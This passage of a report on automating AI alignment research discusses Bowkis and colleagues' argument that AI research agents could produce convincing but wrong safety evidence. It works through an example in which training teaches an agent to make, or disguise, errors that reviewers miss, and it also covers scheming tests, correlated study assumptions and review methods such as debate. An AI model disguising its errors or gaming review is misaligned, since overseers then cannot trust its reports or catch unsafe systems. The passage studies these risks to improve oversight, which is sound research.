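People can also check a random sample of the work that automated checks have passed. This can reveal confident mistakes that the software does not flag, and it provides the error rate needed to set the interval between checks. The sample has to be fairly large, though. If 30 outputs contain no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 outputs with no errors.

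Human judgement may also be most valuable before any results exist. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that AI is rapidly taking over the execution of AI safety research, so the two main bottlenecks are now turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. Writing in March, Africa thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months. The TASTE results fit that forecast so far, but the TasteVal results complicate it, because Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts once someone had supplied a question and a score.

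### Automated safety research as a hard case

Many researchers hope to automate AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, so that safety work can keep up with more capable models. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that automating this research could produce convincing but wrong evidence that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone.

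Their argument begins with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people make systematic errors of judgement. For example, nobody can safely test whether a powerful AI system would cause a disaster by giving it the chance to. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results apply to the real system. If people train an AI to do research using their own flawed judgements, it will learn to make errors that they do not notice.

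Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, and reviewers catch 80 of them. Training then removes nine tenths of the errors that reviewers catch and none of the others. The agent now makes 28 errors, and reviewers catch eight. The work has improved, but review has become a less reliable check, because it catches 29% of errors instead of 80%. The number of undetected errors is still 20, but it would rise if the agent produced more research, or if training taught it to disguise errors instead of avoiding them.

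Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI agents that do research to make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming, the covert pursuit of hidden goals.

Errors can also arise when evidence is combined, even if every individual study is sound. Suppose people start with even odds that a model is scheming, and ten studies each halve those odds. If the studies are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being false, and the studies are uninformative if it is. The probability is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. AI researchers that share weights and training data may be especially likely to share such assumptions.

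In most sciences, later work exposes many of these mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that later work in alignment may come too late, because an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

One reply is that much alignment research does not depend on human judgement in this way. Chen and colleagues used public benchmarks to decide whether their automated researchers had reduced deception, sycophancy and other failures, and an agent cannot raise a benchmark score just by writing a persuasive report. This reply works well for problems that people already know how to measure, but someone still has to judge what the scores mean. The full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), acknowledges that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and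 that the benchmarks only stand in for how models behave in real use. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training.

Human researchers also share assumptions and make undetected errors. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but argue that automation will probably make the problem worse. They give reasons to expect that, but they don't directly compare human and AI research. Many errors by current models are still fairly easy to catch.

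Better review methods might narrow the gap. Bowkis and colleagues discuss breaking a difficult judgement into easier ones, or having two AI systems debate a claim so that a person has to settle only the decisive point. Some of the easier questions will still need judgement, and existing methods do not specify how to recombine answers whose errors are related. Discussion among human reviewers may also help. In TASTE, discussion and filtering for strong confidence together raised agreement from 53% to 68%, although reviewers who agree can still be wrong.

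Bowkis and colleagues also propose an experiment that could settle part of the dispute. One team would have an agent hide errors in a set of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI assistance. The results would show which kinds of error each review method misses, much as the planted figures did for financial reports.
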